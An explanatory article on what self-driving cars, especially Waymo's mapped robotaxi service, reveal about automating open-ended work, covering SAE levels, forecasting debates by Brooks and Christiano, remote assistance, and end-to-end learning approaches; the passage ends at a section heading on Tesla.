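# What self-driving cars show about automating other open-ended work

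## Driving as a task, and why it is used as evidence

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that uses sensors and software to do the driver's work for all or part of a trip. In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that a vehicle had driven itself at 90 kilometres an hour on the autobahn outside Munich. Rodney Brooks recalls being there for the announcement in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019). Today Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sells rides in robotaxis, which are taxis with no human driver on board.

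Driving is an open-ended task, meaning that nobody can list in advance every situation that might arise. No other attempt to automate such a task in the physical world has gone on so long or cost so much, and people often cite it when they argue about the future of AI. Some argue that if cars needed this long, automating nursing, plumbing or legal work must be further off than its promoters think. Others note that the systems that reached the streets do only one job inside a mapped area, and conclude that useful AI need not be very general and might be safer if it isn't. Both arguments compare driving with other work, so they depend on what kind of task driving is.

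### Levels of automation

Carmakers and journalists use "self-driving" for anything from a car that holds its lane to a vehicle with no steering wheel. SAE International's engineering standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), discourages the term for this reason and sorts systems into six levels by what the person still has to do.

The levels of driving automation divide the "dynamic driving task" between a person and software. This task is everything a driver does from moment to moment to get a vehicle through traffic, excluding decisions about whether, when and where to travel. At Level 0 a person does all of it, even in a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. Level 1 software handles either steering or speed. Level 2 software handles both, but the driver still watches the road and corrects whatever the software misses. At Level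 3 the software performs the entire task, including watching the road, while a person stays ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready, because the software also handles its own breakdowns, as long as the car stays within the conditions its makers designed it for. Level 5 removes that restriction, so the car can go wherever and whenever a typically skilled human driver could, and only something like a white-out or a flooded road would stop it.

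SAE International classes Levels 1 and 2 as driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving. For replacing labour, the bigger step is Level 4, because a Level 3 car still needs a qualified person who is awake. In a Level 4 car that person can sleep, and if the car handles whole trips, they don't have to be in it.

A system's level describes what the manufacturer designed it to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could determine the level. "Level 4" therefore means that nobody on board has to watch the road, not that the car drives well. Higher levels also do not always require better engineering. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, and a Level 3 system that can handle open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

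### Where the car can go, and what happens when it is stuck

The shuttle and the robotaxi differ in their operational design domain, which is the set of roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours for which engineers designed the system. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. Another example is a truck that carries parts from a port to a distribution centre 30 miles away along prescribed roads. The most visible part of a robotaxi's domain is the geofence, the boundary outside which the car will not drive itself. Waymo's cars have such limits and so count as Level 4. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) presents Level 5 as a goal that remains hard to reach. A company may limit the domain for business reasons, such as expected revenue or risk management, as well as technical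 ones, so a small domain does not prove that the technology is weak.

When a Level 4 car is about to leave the domain it was designed for, or a part fails, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. Sometimes the car can stop in its lane, but on a fast freeway it may have to get out of moving traffic first. This fallback helps engineers a great deal because software that can stop safely does not have to handle every situation, whereas a surgeon halfway through an operation has no equivalent way to stop.

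When a car stops, staff elsewhere can often get it moving again, which is called remote assistance. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops in front of an object that appears too large to drive over. A person looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The person never steers, so under SAE's standard the software still performs the whole driving task. Used as a measure of how much work the software has taken over, this classification overstates its share, because a person made the one hard judgement.

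The bag belongs to the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to decide whether a system is reliable. The tail is hard to cover by testing. As an invented example, suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, and each occurs once every ten million miles on average. A car then meets one about every thousand miles. If they occur independently, the chance that a fleet misses a particular kind over *m* million miles is e^(−m/10). After a million test miles, the fleet has had about a thousand odd encounters but has still never seen roughly 9,050 of the 10,000 kinds. After ten million miles, about 3,700 remain unseen.

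A company that repairs each failure after its first appearance will therefore improve slowly, however well the car performs on an ordinary day. A Tesla enthusiast once offered Brooks a ride on a Massachusetts highway to show him how far the technology had come. Brooks replied that average performance leaves out the edge cases, and that the edge cases were what was delaying deployment. (Andrej Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's AI work, calls the slog from 90% to 99% to 99.9% reliability the "march of nines".)

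### Narrow systems and general agents

Some people suspect that good driving takes something close to general intelligence, because software that dealt sensibly with situations it had never met would not need to work through the list. Assessing this idea requires defining two terms. A narrow (or bounded) system does one kind of task within stated limits, because its makers built it for that and nobody has permitted it to do anything else. A general agent pursues goals across many kinds of task and chooses its own steps and tools.

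A Waymo car is narrow in this sense. A Level 5 car could drive in more places and conditions, but it would still only drive; it could not book a hotel. A system that is narrow in what it may do can still have an open-ended task, because open-endedness concerns what may happen to the system. Driving combines narrowness and open-endedness to an unusual degree, which is a large part of why it is an interesting test case.

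### Driving compared with other work

Driving can usefully be compared with the work of a two-armed household robot or an office agent, which is a general agent that works through a computer by typing and clicking.

| Feature | Driving | Two-armed household robot | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Two: steering, and acceleration or braking | About 14: six joints and a gripper on each arm | Any text, click or command |
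| Goal | A destination from the passenger | A loose request, such as tidying a kitchen | A brief that may change during the work |
| Rules | Traffic law and signs, common to all drivers | The household's habits, mostly unwritten | Law, company policy and custom, different for each employer |
| Feedback | Fractions of a second for steering | Seconds for a grasp | Seconds for a program that will not run, months for a bad contract |
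| Typical serious mistake | Injury or death | Breakage, sometimes injury | Often correctable; a payment or a deleted file may not be |
| Permission | Driving licence or government permit | Usually the owner's consent and product-safety law | Usually the employer's consent |

Driving looks easiest in terms of its controls. If each control could take only ten values, the car would have a hundred possible actions at any moment and the robot a hundred trillion. An office agent with a hundred keys can produce 10^40 different strings of twenty keystrokes. A small change in steering angle also normally changes the car's path only slightly, whereas one misplaced space can make a command delete a whole disk instead of a single folder.

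These advantages help anyone who has to train or check the software. But the number of controls limits only what the software can do, not what it has to tell apart before acting. A jury has only two possible verdicts, but choosing between them can still be hard. When there is an object in the lane, the only choice may be whether to brake, and the right answer depends on whether the object is an empty bag or a lump of concrete.

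The standard divides the dynamic driving task into six subtasks, two of which are steering and acceleration. The other four are watching the road and recognising what is there, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. A Level 2 system controls both steering and acceleration, but it still needs a human driver because it can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on the road.

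Other road users make recognition harder because they have intentions and they react. Someone who wants to merge will edge over and see whether the car behind gives way. In 2019 Brooks complained that Tesla's lane-changing software did not use brake lights or turn signals and relied only on other cars' current positions and movements. Such software fully controls steering and speed but lacks information that any human driver would use to predict what other cars will do in the next two seconds.

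The goal is also less fixed than it looks. The passenger chooses the address, which is not part of the driving task. But remote staff may revise the goal during the trip, for instance by giving the car a new path around unannounced roadworks, and a car that is pulling over after a fault is no longer heading for the passenger's destination at all. The address also doesn't specify how long the car should wait behind a double-parked van before crossing the centre line, or whether it should let the passenger out at the door and block the street or drive on another fifty metres. Drivers constantly trade speed against safety, comfort and courtesy, and nobody has written down how much weight each should get. Still, everyone can tell whether the car has arrived, while it is less clear when a task like "tidy the kitchen" is finished.

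Driving is easier to automate than housework in one respect, because it has written rules. But drivers also have to know when those rules don't apply. SAE International gives the examples of a police officer announcing over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a particular stop sign, a motorist flashing headlamps to invite someone to overtake, and emergency crews sending traffic off a freeway after a crash. Where lane lines have faded, the software has to work out the lane from a map or from the vehicle ahead. Traffic rules also change at borders, and even Level 5 requires a car to cope only within its own region of the world.

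Driving software gets the quickest feedback on the errors that matter least. Sensors register a drift out of the lane almost at once, and the software corrects it. A flaw that shows up once in ten million miles may stay hidden for years in a small fleet, and may kill someone when it appears. At 65 miles an hour a car covers 29 metres every second, so there is rarely time to ask for advice. A household robot can usually pause while holding a plate, and an office agent's draft can wait for review, which is one reason to doubt that other jobs need driving's level of reliability.

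A driverless service may need a licence from public authorities before it can open, whereas an employer can start using an office agent immediately. The service's opening date can therefore depend on officials as well as engineers, and outsiders who judge the technology by that date will tend to underrate it.

Driving thus has simpler controls and a simpler goal than much other work, but it requires faster responses and mistakes have worse consequences. These differences don't settle whether to expect driving to be automated early or late, and informed people have given opposite answers.

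### Brooks: driving as a lower bound

Brooks is a roboticist who co-founded iRobot and once ran MIT's AI laboratory. He wrote in May 2019, when a round of confident predictions was failing. Elon Musk had just forecast that within a year Tesla would have a million cars on the road with hardware reliable enough that nobody would need to pay attention. Brooks set three conditions for a true driverless taxi: it has no safety driver, members of the public choose the destination and pay, and it drives on ordinary streets in ordinary traffic. He correctly predicted that Tesla would have no such taxis by the end of 2020.

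Brooks's larger argument concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he takes to mean human-level capability in all areas. He reasons that an AGI could drive, because people can, but that a self-driving car does not need an AGI's other abilities. AGI therefore cannot arrive before self-driving cars. Brooks took his date for self-driving cars from Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project and by then ran the start-up Aurora. Urmson expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly, "over the next 30 to 50 years". If driving takes until at least 2049, AGI takes at least as long, and the 37% of respondents at a 2018 conference who expected human-level AI within five to ten years were far too optimistic.

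Write T(X) for the date by which machines can do X. Brooks's core claim is then

T(AGI) ≥ T(driving),

and given his definition it is hard to fault. Readers objected that cities could adapt their roads to suit the cars, or that cars could exchange messages with each other. Brooks answered, fairly, that this was beside the point. He even agreed that adapted roads were the likeliest route to driverless cars.

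The inequality rules out little. Engineering, translation and mathematics are also parts of AGI, and the inequality doesn't show whether they will be automated before or after driving. Inferring slow progress everywhere from slow progress on self-driving cars requires a separate premise, that driving is among the easier things people do. Brooks believes this and calls driving "a very low bound", but he gives little argument for it.

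The date is also doubtful. One reader collected interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a gradual rollout over 30 to 50 years. Brooks replied that the early deployments would be confined to easy places and that Urmson's long range referred to Level 5. Urmson's wording better fits the reader's interpretation, that he was describing how long driverless cars would take to spread. Such an estimate does not set a lower bound on when the technology will be invented.

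There is also a circularity, because any forecast for driving assumes something about progress in the rest of AI. If researchers built an AGI in 2035 by some other route, it could presumably learn to drive, so T(driving) would be 2035 at the latest. The inequality would still hold, but a forecast that put driving later than 2035 would have been wrong.

A more careful version of the argument treats the slow progress as evidence rather than proof. Suppose somebody in 2023 thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, then learned that no company had reached Level 5. If AGI is not coming by 2035, that failure is unsurprising, perhaps 95% likely. If AGI is coming by then, the likelihood of the failure depends on how early driving should be automated. A person who thinks driving is relatively easy to automate might give only a 30% chance that it would still be unsolved twelve years before AGI,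 and should then cut the forecast for AGI from 50% to 24%. A person who thinks twelve years is long enough for an entirely new branch of AI to develop might say 80%, and should cut the forecast only to 46%. These numbers are made up, but the example shows how two people with the same evidence can reach different forecasts because they disagree about how hard driving is compared with everything else.

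### Christiano: driving as a hard case

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for early work on training models from human feedback, took up that question in July 2023, though not in reply to Brooks. He said that people treat driving as an easy problem that AI should solve many years before software engineering, but that nobody really knows this. Evolution made humans excellent at perceiving the world and reacting to it quickly, he argued, so driving could easily be as hard for a machine as engineering or science, or harder.

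This is an old idea, which roboticists call Moravec's paradox after Hans Moravec: tasks that people find effortless are often the hardest for machines. In the mid-twentieth century, it was fairly common to assume that science must be difficult to automate and perception easy. That assumption had become unpopular well before 2016, so Christiano was not inventing an excuse after the fact.

The time it takes to learn a task depends on what the student lacks at the start, and may have little to do with how much the task involves. A teenager can learn to drive in some tens of hours because they already have a visual system that evolved over hundreds of millions of years and a childhood's practice at guessing what other people are about to do. An engineering degree takes years because people start with so little of what it requires.

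The argument removes the reason for assuming that driving is easier for a machine than engineering, which is all Christiano claimed. It does not show that engineering is easier, because evolution did not prepare people for motorway speeds, and engineers also rely on inherited skills when they picture how parts fit together or work out what a client wants. If Christiano is right, Brooks's inequality still holds but loses most of its interest, because slow progress on cars would tell us little about the pace of software or science.

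Christiano did expect one lesson from self-driving cars to hold throughout machine learning. The gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" turned out to be much larger than an outsider would guess from scores on academic tests. He admitted that he had underestimated this gap himself, and his record of bets reflected that.

### The ten-city bets

Early in 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Everybody disagreed with him, so he made about a dozen similar bets. He had spent ten to twenty hours looking into the field, and that April he put the chance at 60%, which gave him an expected gain of 20 cents per dollar bet. He bet mainly to put his view on the record. By 2018 his estimate had fallen below 50%, and in July 2023 he lost. The only fairly clear case was Phoenix, where Waymo's service first arguably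 met the terms in 2022. In San Francisco riders still had to join a waiting list, and California's regulators had postponed a vote on whether Waymo could charge for driverless rides there.

The bets all depended on roughly the same event, so losing a dozen of them is little more evidence than losing one. A forecaster who had said 10% gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.9, while one who had said 60% gave it 0.4, so the outcome favours the first forecaster by a little over two to one. That is some evidence, but not enough to justify a major change in worldview. Christiano decided that 30% to 40% would have been a sensible forecast in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as his own 60%.

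He also disputed the common claim that experts had been wildly optimistic. Almost everyone he consulted had thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars had thought it was crazy. The optimism he found was in company valuations, vague headlines and Musk's announcements. But he had consulted only people he happened to talk to, and at least one insider, Urmson, had once expected driverless cars to be so common by 2020 that his son would not need a licence.

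Self-driving cars, and his experience of things taking longer than expected, had made Christiano somewhat more cautious about AI as a whole. He still gave about a 30% chance that by July 2033 there would be AI systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert.

A reader then asked whether he would take the ten-city bet again at even odds, with a deadline of July 2028. He said yes, and gave a median of two and a half years, or about January 2026, for when a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the fifty largest US cities. Some of the original bets also required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes, and for that version he gave three and a half years, or about January 2027. He had raised both figures within a minute of posting them, and told readers to take that into account when judging how stable they were.

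On 24 February 2026 Waymo opened its service to the first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) puts the new total at ten metropolitan areas, and Associated Press' *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026) gives the same number. TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026) lists the earlier six as Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin. By this count, the original forecast was off by two years and seven months, and the revised median by less than two months.

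This count favours the forecaster a little. Orlando is not among the fifty largest cities by population within the city limits, though other cities soon made up for it. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the total at 14 in early September, with Denver and San Diego among the additions. A more serious objection is that the four cities opened in February admitted only invited riders at first. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that anyone in Dallas could hail a car from 4 August, and a later entry reports the same for San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa from 14 October. If only Waymo cities open to everybody count, the tenth cannot have come before August 2026, at least seven months after his median. The forecast was still close for someone who said he knew only what had been publicly announced.

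For the version about commutes, however, the median falls in January 2027, and Christiano may have been too hopeful again. A zone has to contain both ends of a commute to cover it. If where people live had no bearing on where they work, a zone with half of a city's homes and half of its workplaces would cover only about a quarter of its commutes. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026) gives the first service zones in the three Texas cities as 25 to 60 square miles each, while Houston alone covers more than 600. Those launch zones were far too small to meet this version's requirement.

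## Waymo: driverless service inside mapped areas

Waymo's service zones cover streets that its own vehicles have already driven and mapped. Engineers have disagreed for years about whether a driverless car should need such a map, or any sensors besides cameras. Waymo's cars use a stored map and three kinds of sensor, and the software can send a question to a person when those are not enough.

### From the map to the brakes

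The high-definition map records the lanes and other fixed features of each street. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes it as a "prior", an expectation that new sensor data can override. For example, the car should obey a temporary stop sign that isn't on the map. The map helps most in poor visibility and at complicated junctions, and it frees the onboard computer to process what has changed.

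Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and gives the shape of the surroundings to within millimetres. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Radar measures how fast things are moving, and it works through rain, fog and dust that can obscure a camera's view.

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) is Waymo's fullest account of how its cars then process the sensor data. A learned component called the sensor fusion encoder combines the three streams over time. It produces a list of objects and their properties, which an engineer can read, and embeddings, which are strings of numbers that encode information in a form the model learned during training. A decoder uses both to predict what other road users will do and generate a trajectory for the car.

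Before the car follows that trajectory, a separate layer of software checks it against traffic law and the limits of physics, and blocks it if it would break a rule or risk a collision. Waymo chose not to train a single network to turn camera images straight into steering commands, partly because it is hard to inspect how such a network reaches a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, also argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models hallucinate, and a car can't refresh and try again.

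The readable list of objects makes the check possible. Software can test a trajectory against "there is a red light here", but not against a string of unexplained numbers. Waymo calls the checking layer independent, but it may not be fully so. The decoder that proposes the trajectory also supplies signals for checking it, so if the encoder misses a pedestrian, the check may miss her too.

Sometimes the software can't find a good way forward. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car facing oddly arranged traffic cones. The car sends a question about which lane the cones close, and a staff member answers after checking live camera feeds and a 3D picture of the scene, rewinding if necessary. Staff can also mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. On one blocked, narrow street, they guided a car onto a private driveway, which it would normally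 avoid, so that a truck could get by.

The software keeps checking the road while it waits, and it may reject the advice. If stopping is the safest choice, the car stops. It can often start driving again on its own, but sometimes roadside staff have to come and drive it away.

### Practice in simulation

The industry used to build driving software from many small modules, such as one to detect pedestrians, one to track cars and one to notice a light turning green. Waymo found that these modules became impossible to maintain as the service grew. It now starts from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, and adapts it to drive, simulate traffic and grade driving. The resulting models are too big to run in a car, so engineers train smaller ones to imitate them, a technique called distillation.

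The simulator has to model how other traffic responds to the Waymo. Suppose a car cuts across three lanes in front of a Waymo on a freeway. In a replay of the recording, the other traffic would carry on as it did on the day, whatever the Waymo now did. In Waymo's closed-loop simulation, the surrounding cars react when it brakes or swerves, so the software can learn by trial and error, with rewards and penalties. The grading model, called the Critic, also searches records of real trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains on them, tests the result in simulation and releases it once its safety process has approved it.

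Waymo uses simulation to encounter rare situations sooner than its cars would on the road. It has simulated tens of billions of miles, compared with a few hundred million driven on real roads, but each simulated mile is less useful. Waymo holds that no amount of simulation or driving with a test driver can replace miles in which the software is solely responsible, because those miles reveal situations that simulators and people mask.

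Another reason to discount them is that the driver, the simulator and the Critic all descend from the same foundation model. Waymo built the Critic so that the driving software would not evaluate itself, but if the foundation model represents some kind of event badly, that event could be rare in the simulation, the driver could handle it badly, and the Critic could miss the problem. Real streets are the only part of the loop free of the model's errors.

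### Opening a city

Claims Journal's *Waymo Continues to Broaden US Robotaxi Footprint* (2025) describes the usual steps for opening service in a new city. People first drive the cars to map the streets and collect data. The cars then drive themselves under supervision, and Waymo gradually admits the public and removes the supervisors. In the newest cities, Waymo has removed the supervisors before admitting the public. *Waymo launching driverless robotaxis in 5 more cities* (Wessling, 2025) reports that only employees could ride when Waymo took the safety drivers out of its Miami cars on 18 November 2025.

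During these months the company compares the car's local performance with an established baseline and adjusts the software for the city's peculiarities. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes those adjustments as "becoming fewer with every city", but gives no numbers. Much of the remaining work is unrelated to software. Before opening in San Diego, for example, Waymo had to train first responders and seek wider permits from the state.

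Posts by Waymo and others make it possible to date the last stages for five cities.

| City | Driverless, employees only | First invited riders | Open to anyone | Days from invited riders to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Soon after 18 November 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 161 |
| San Antonio | Soon after 18 November 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 232 |
| Nashville | Not dated | April 2026 | 25 June 2026 | 56 to 85 |
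| San Diego | Soon after 8 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 43 |
| Tampa | Soon after 8 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 43 |

The last stage has clearly become shorter, and so has the one before it. Employees were the only passengers for up to 14 weeks in Dallas and San Antonio, but for less than eight in San Diego and Tampa. Denver is an exception, because it took its first riders on the same day as San Diego and Tampa but did not open to everyone when they did in October.

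There is no sign that the whole process, from arrival to first public rider, was faster in later cities, though the starting points available for comparison differ somewhat. Waymo (2025) named Dallas as a coming city in July 2025, about seven months before the first riders. San Diego took ten months from its announcement, even though Waymo had already visited and found that the car adapted easily. Tampa took a little over nine months from the arrival of human-driven cars.

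An early start also doesn't guarantee an early opening. Waymo brought its first human-driven cars to Minneapolis and New Orleans in the same week as Tampa, but neither was among the 14 cities with public riders in September. Washington, which Waymo had named alongside Dallas in July 2025, wasn't among them either.

Waymo expanded more slowly in its first decade. According to Electrek, it took years to get from a small zone in Chandler, Arizona, to the whole Phoenix area and then to San Francisco. The time per city has since fallen to under a year, and may have stopped falling. Much of the recent acceleration comes from preparing many cities at once. A company that needs ten months per city can open nine in ten months if it starts them together.

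### From 2009 to half a million rides a week

Google began the project in 2009 and made it a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. When Waymo applied to California for permission to run cars there without test drivers, it said its cars had covered 5 million miles on public roads in nearly a decade. It had already introduced driverless cars in the Phoenix area, and it told the state that such cars stay within a defined area where it has tested them extensively. In September 2020, Waymo (2020) reported more than 20 million self-driven miles and 15 billion simulated miles.

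Those totals include miles with a test driver in the seat, so they don't compare directly with later figures, which count only driverless miles. In May 2024 the fleet was driving tens of thousands of driverless miles a day. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that by February 2026 about 3,000 vehicles were driving over four million miles a week, or more than 570,000 a day, and giving over 400,000 rides a week. Internet Info Agency's *Waymo Launches Paid Autonomous Ride Service in Three Cities* (2026) put the September figures at more than 4,000 vehicles and 500,000 weekly rides. All of these are rounded minimums, but they suggest that Waymo grew by adding cars rather than by increasing the number of rides per car, which stayed at around 130 a week.

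Waymo's driverless service went from five cities in November 2025 to 14 in September 2026. In November 2026, CNN counted 13 operating areas and reported that cars had used freeways in five of them until Waymo paused freeway driving that month (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo's service does not cover the whole of any city (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14*, 2026), but its zones are growing. In late October, the company set out to add nearly 250 square miles within a week or so across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). That is four to ten times the area of each zone Waymo opened with in Texas.

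Waymo's driverless miles are less varied than a list of 14 cities suggests. The company reports 271.3 million of them through June 2026, and its breakdown covers only five areas. Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles account for 89% of the miles, and snow hardly ever covers the lane markings in those three areas.

### What the car owes to general training

A Waymo is a narrow system, but a narrow system can contain a model with broad knowledge. Since 2024, Waymo has been using Google's Gemini, which is trained on text and images from many kinds of sources. The question is how much of the driving depends on Gemini.

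The best published measurements come from a research model rather than from the cars on the street. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, a small version of Gemini trained further on driving records. It received images from cameras around the car, an instruction such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions, and it wrote out the car's future positions as plain text. It used no lidar, radar or high-definition map.

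One test used nuScenes, a public collection with about six hours of driving. It measured the average distance between the predicted positions and the human driver's actual positions over the next three seconds. A model that started from random numbers, with no general training, had an error of 0.37 metres. Starting from Gemini, which already had general training, reduced the error to 0.32 metres, and adding Waymo's own large store of driving data reduced it to 0.29.

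This is limited evidence for general training, because six hours is very little driving and broad prior knowledge helps most when examples are scarce. The benchmark is also rather easy. Ego-MLP, a simple network that uses the car's recent motion and no information about the road, has an error of 0.35 metres, lower than that of the version of EMMA that started from random numbers.

A larger benchmark, built from Waymo's own driving and looking five seconds ahead, gives a less flattering picture of general training. Wayformer, a specialised model that relies on lidar and detailed road data, had an error of 0.628 metres. EMMA with Gemini's general training had 0.681, slightly worse. It overtook Wayformer only after training on some 24 million of Waymo's driving examples, which cut the error to 0.610, and it reached 0.543 when it also wrote out its reasoning before choosing a path. (The comparison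 favours EMMA a little, because the specialised models do not seem to have had the extra data.)

The model's driving improved by 6.7% when its reasoning step picked out the objects that mattered, described what they were doing and stated a decision. A general description of the scene, such as the weather and road type, did not improve its driving. Writing out its reasoning seems to help the model only if what it writes is about driving.

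All these scores measure how closely the model's path matches a human driver's. They can't show whether the car would have crashed, since nothing in the recordings reacts to it. Hwang and colleagues did not propose putting the model on the road as it stood. The model could not use lidar or radar, it needed more computing power than conventional models, and testing it properly would have required resource-intensive simulation.

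Waymo uses Gemini more cautiously in the cars on the street. Alongside the sensor fusion encoder, they run a vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on images and text together. Waymo trained this model, called the Driving VLM, using Gemini and then refined it on driving. It supplies hints about what a scene means. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes beside it are clear, a system that looks only for free space might drive past. The Driving VLM can signal that the car should take another route or turn round. It can also help interpret a police officer's hand signals after a crash. Waymo has found such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space, so the faster encoder handles the moment-to-moment driving.

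Judging by these accounts, only one component of the car uses general pretraining, mostly to handle rare situations. The sensors, maps, encoder and checking layer are specific to driving, though some of their methods come from language models. Vanhoucke's 2025 talk, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, presented a Waymo model that treats the movements of road users as sentences and predicts them as a chatbot predicts words. A model built this way can still be trained only on traffic data, without the general knowledge a chatbot gets from text.

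The order of events also suggests that broad knowledge was not essential to start a driverless service. In October 2024, when driverless cars were already carrying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, Waymo (2024) quoted its head of research, Drago Anguelov, still describing a Waymo Foundation Model as an "opportunity". It is harder to tell whether general training then helped the company add nine cities so quickly. The timing fits, but Waymo also had far more driving data and cars by then, and neither of its posts on the deployed system gives a figure for how much worse the car would drive without the Driving VLM.

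### How often people help

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff assist their vehicles. All seven declined to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora, a driverless-truck company, answered that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, called the number a trade secret in his letter to the senator and added that requests per mile had fallen considerably.

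McNamara also argued that a raw count would mislead, because some requests are only about whether the car is clean or empty, and in the vast majority of cases the software resolves the question before anyone answers. That is a fair objection to the raw count, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan, and Waymo withheld that figure too.

The figures Waymo disclosed allow a rough upper limit on how many answers remote staff give per ride. About 70 remote staff are on duty at any time, half in the Philippines and half in the United States. Together they work 11,760 hours a week for 400,000 rides, or a little under two minutes per ride. If each answer took 20 seconds, staff who never paused could give about five per ride. The true number must be lower, because staff wait between requests and some of them deal with collisions and towing.

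The same figures rule out the possibility that people in distant offices are driving the cars. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, which is a guess, they take about 267,000 hours to drive four million miles, so there is at most one hour of remote work for every 23 hours of driving. The figures don't show how often remote workers answer questions from the cars. It could be once or twice on every ride, or on only one ride in a hundred.

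The delay on the line to the Philippines is typically 250 milliseconds each way, against 150 for the American centres. This worries the senator's office, which cites research that found 300 milliseconds dangerous for remote driving. But Waymo's staff advise the car, which controls its own brakes, and they need several seconds to look at the scene and answer, so an extra tenth of a second changes little. If the connection fails, the car should find a place to pull over by itself. Waymo's closest equivalent to remote driving is a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour. As of February, nobody had used it outside training.

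Bad advice from remote workers is the more serious problem. The companies all assured Markey that their software would ignore a dangerous suggestion, but federal investigators found that a Waymo had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information that its software could have rejected.

Sometimes advice is not enough and someone has to drive the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to move a Waymo during the response to a shooting. The officer took about 30 seconds to get in and nearly another minute, in contact with the company, to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a nearby garage.

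The cars can reasonably be called autonomous if the word means that software does the driving and nobody watches each car, but that doesn't mean the service could run without people. Judging how far it is from that point requires knowing the share of rides that would have ended at the roadside if nobody had answered the car's request for help. Neither Waymo nor any of the other six companies gave the senator a figure that could be used to calculate that share.

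## Tesla and Wayve: one learned driver for every road

Tesla and the British company Wayve want to avoid mapping each city in detail. Each trains a single model to drive using sensor data and expects it to handle unfamiliar cities much as a licensed person does. Tesla has tried this with paying passengers and nobody at the wheel, while Wayve still keeps a professional driver in the car.

### From camera images to a path

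In end-to-end driving, one learned model turns sensor input into a path or controls. It replaces separately engineered modules, so nobody has to write code that lists the pedestrians or decides who goes first at a junction. The input is typically video from cameras around the car, the car's recent motion and a route instruction such as "turn right". The output is usually a list of positions for the car over the next few seconds, which a simple controller follows by steering and braking. The process repeats many times a second.

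Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* contrasts this with older systems, which combined thousands of hand-written rules with a high-definition map. During his PhD, Alex Kendall came to see such systems as expensive and inflexible. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* recounts that he founded Wayve in 2017 to replace them with end-to-end learning. Tesla rebuilt its customer software in a similar way in 2024.

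The simplest way to train such a model is imitation. Engineers give it a recorded scene, compare the path it predicts with the path the human driver took, and adjust the model slightly to shrink the gap. They repeat this over millions of recordings.

Imitation alone produces a fragile driver, because people mostly stay in the middle of their lane and rarely show how to return to it. Suppose a model makes ten decisions a second and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going off course at each one. If it always recovered by the next decision, it would be off course for an average of 0.06 decisions in the first minute. If it never recovered, because its training included nothing like its new position, it would be off course for an average of about 18. Without recovery, the expected error grows with the square of the length of the drive.

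Engineers therefore need examples of mistakes and how to correct them. When a supervising driver takes over, the recording shows both what went wrong and how the driver responded. These recordings can be ambiguous, because a nervous driver may take over from a car that was about to do the right thing. The model can also practise in simulation, as Waymo's does.

The case for leaving out the detailed map is that most of what it records is visible to the car anyway. Lanes, signs and junctions follow similar patterns in most cities, so a model trained on enough examples should learn how junctions work instead of memorising particular ones. The car still needs ordinary navigation to choose its route, and it loses some information that a camera can't supply, such as the layout of a junction hidden behind a truck.

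### Tesla's supervised software and its taxis

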